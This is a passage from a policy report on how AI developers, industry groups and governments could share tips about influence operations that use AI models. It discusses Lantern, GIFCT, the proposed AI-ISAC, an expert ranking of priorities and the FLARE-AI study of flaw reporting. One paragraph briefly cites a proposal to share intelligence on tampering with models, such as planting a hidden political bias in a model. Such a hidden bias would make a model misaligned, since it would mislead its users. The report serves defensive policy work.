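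With such a system, OpenAI could have sent Anthropic a description of the Kenyan operator's habits, tagged to indicate a returning user. Anthropic would have replied whether the tip was accurate, and the public could have seen from a yearly total how often such tips led to bans. Even an "already banned" reply has some value. When Meta shared signals about a suspected sextortion network, some matched accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed, which gave both companies more confidence in their earlier decisions.

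The exchange could be small. OpenAI had reported a few dozen networks by October 2025, so investigators wouldn't need a database of millions of entries, and a company could have someone read each tip. A smaller exchange would also be easier to audit, which would partly address the complaint that outsiders cannot check what companies share.

Participation may be the harder problem. Fewer than half of Lantern's participants shared any signals in 2025, even though almost everyone supports its purpose. An exchange about political deception would probably have less support. X, where many influence operations appear, has already left GIFCT.

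AI developers also seem to make limited use of the existing exchanges. Anthropic belongs to GIFCT, but GIFCT does not list it among the members that use the hash database or are connecting to it. The database is mainly for files that people upload to online services, so it may be of little use to Anthropic. Lantern's participants shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse in 2025, all from social media companies. Most were links to services that make fake nude images. The Tech Coalition planned a working group for AI companies in 2026.

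### Plans for an AI information-sharing centre

The most prominent proposal for AI is an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Industries such as water, finance and healthcare use these centres to exchange warnings about threats. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber office.

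Seven months later, the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA official Nick Andersen knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating private exchanges. The centre had apparently not opened by early December 2026. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, argued for using existing centres. It has an obvious interest in that answer, but a company that already belongs to a trusted group may well prefer not to join another.

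Other plans have moved faster, but they cover different subjects. In July 2026 the White House set up a group through which AI developers and essential services can share software vulnerabilities that AI systems discover, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. It would cover threats involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an "AI threat fusion center" after Anthropic delayed the release of a model because of its hacking abilities.

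Supporters' descriptions of these plans don't mention influence operations. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) comes closest. It calls for an AI-ISAC through which developers and national security agencies would share intelligence about attempts to tamper with models, including by giving a model a hidden bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. Such an attack changes the model itself, whereas the Chinese users who wrote about data centres needed only an ordinary account and a model that worked normally.

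Officials could interpret "AI-security threat information" broadly enough to include these users, but they have little political reason to, and CISA has already given up its work on election disinformation. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted CISA to lead the protection of the AI industry, which would give companies access to real-time threat intelligence. By November, however, CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). The task force was discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

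A government-led centre would also revive the dispute over officials and online speech. Lantern is open only to companies, so its participants can exchange leads without officials present. That arrangement seems to suit influence operations better, although companies would lose easy access to what intelligence agencies know.

### How experts rank sharing, and what developers do

Experts on AI security generally want more sharing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on structured interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other specialists. Of the areas for work they proposed, participants ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

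A different group of 20 or so people might have ranked the recommendations differently. Several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. Irregular, which employs three of them, sells security testing, and specifications for such testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues do not list information sharing among the recommendations that would help their businesses, so this conflict of interest is less of a reason to doubt its ranking. But the exercise was about AI security, so it does not show how the participants would rank a system for sharing tips about propaganda.

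Developers seldom pass on even technical warnings. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI models and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not share reports by default. A researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models usually had to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues relied on forms, policies and interviews and did not count how many reports each developer had forwarded, so their findings are better evidence of normal procedure than of how often exceptions occur.

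A flaw report should be easier to share than a tip about an influence operation, because it usually involves no accusation. If developers rarely forward flaw reports, they probably need more than goodwill to exchange tips regularly. Flaw report forms also require very different information. One from OpenAI has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has 53. An investigator with a tip for three companies could likewise have to submit it separately to each.

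Longpre and colleagues built a common form, with six required fields, for sending one report to several developers at once. A similar form would have worked for sharing the "Stop News" video prompts, but with stricter limits on personal information, because the operators would never have been customers of most of the developers receiving the report.
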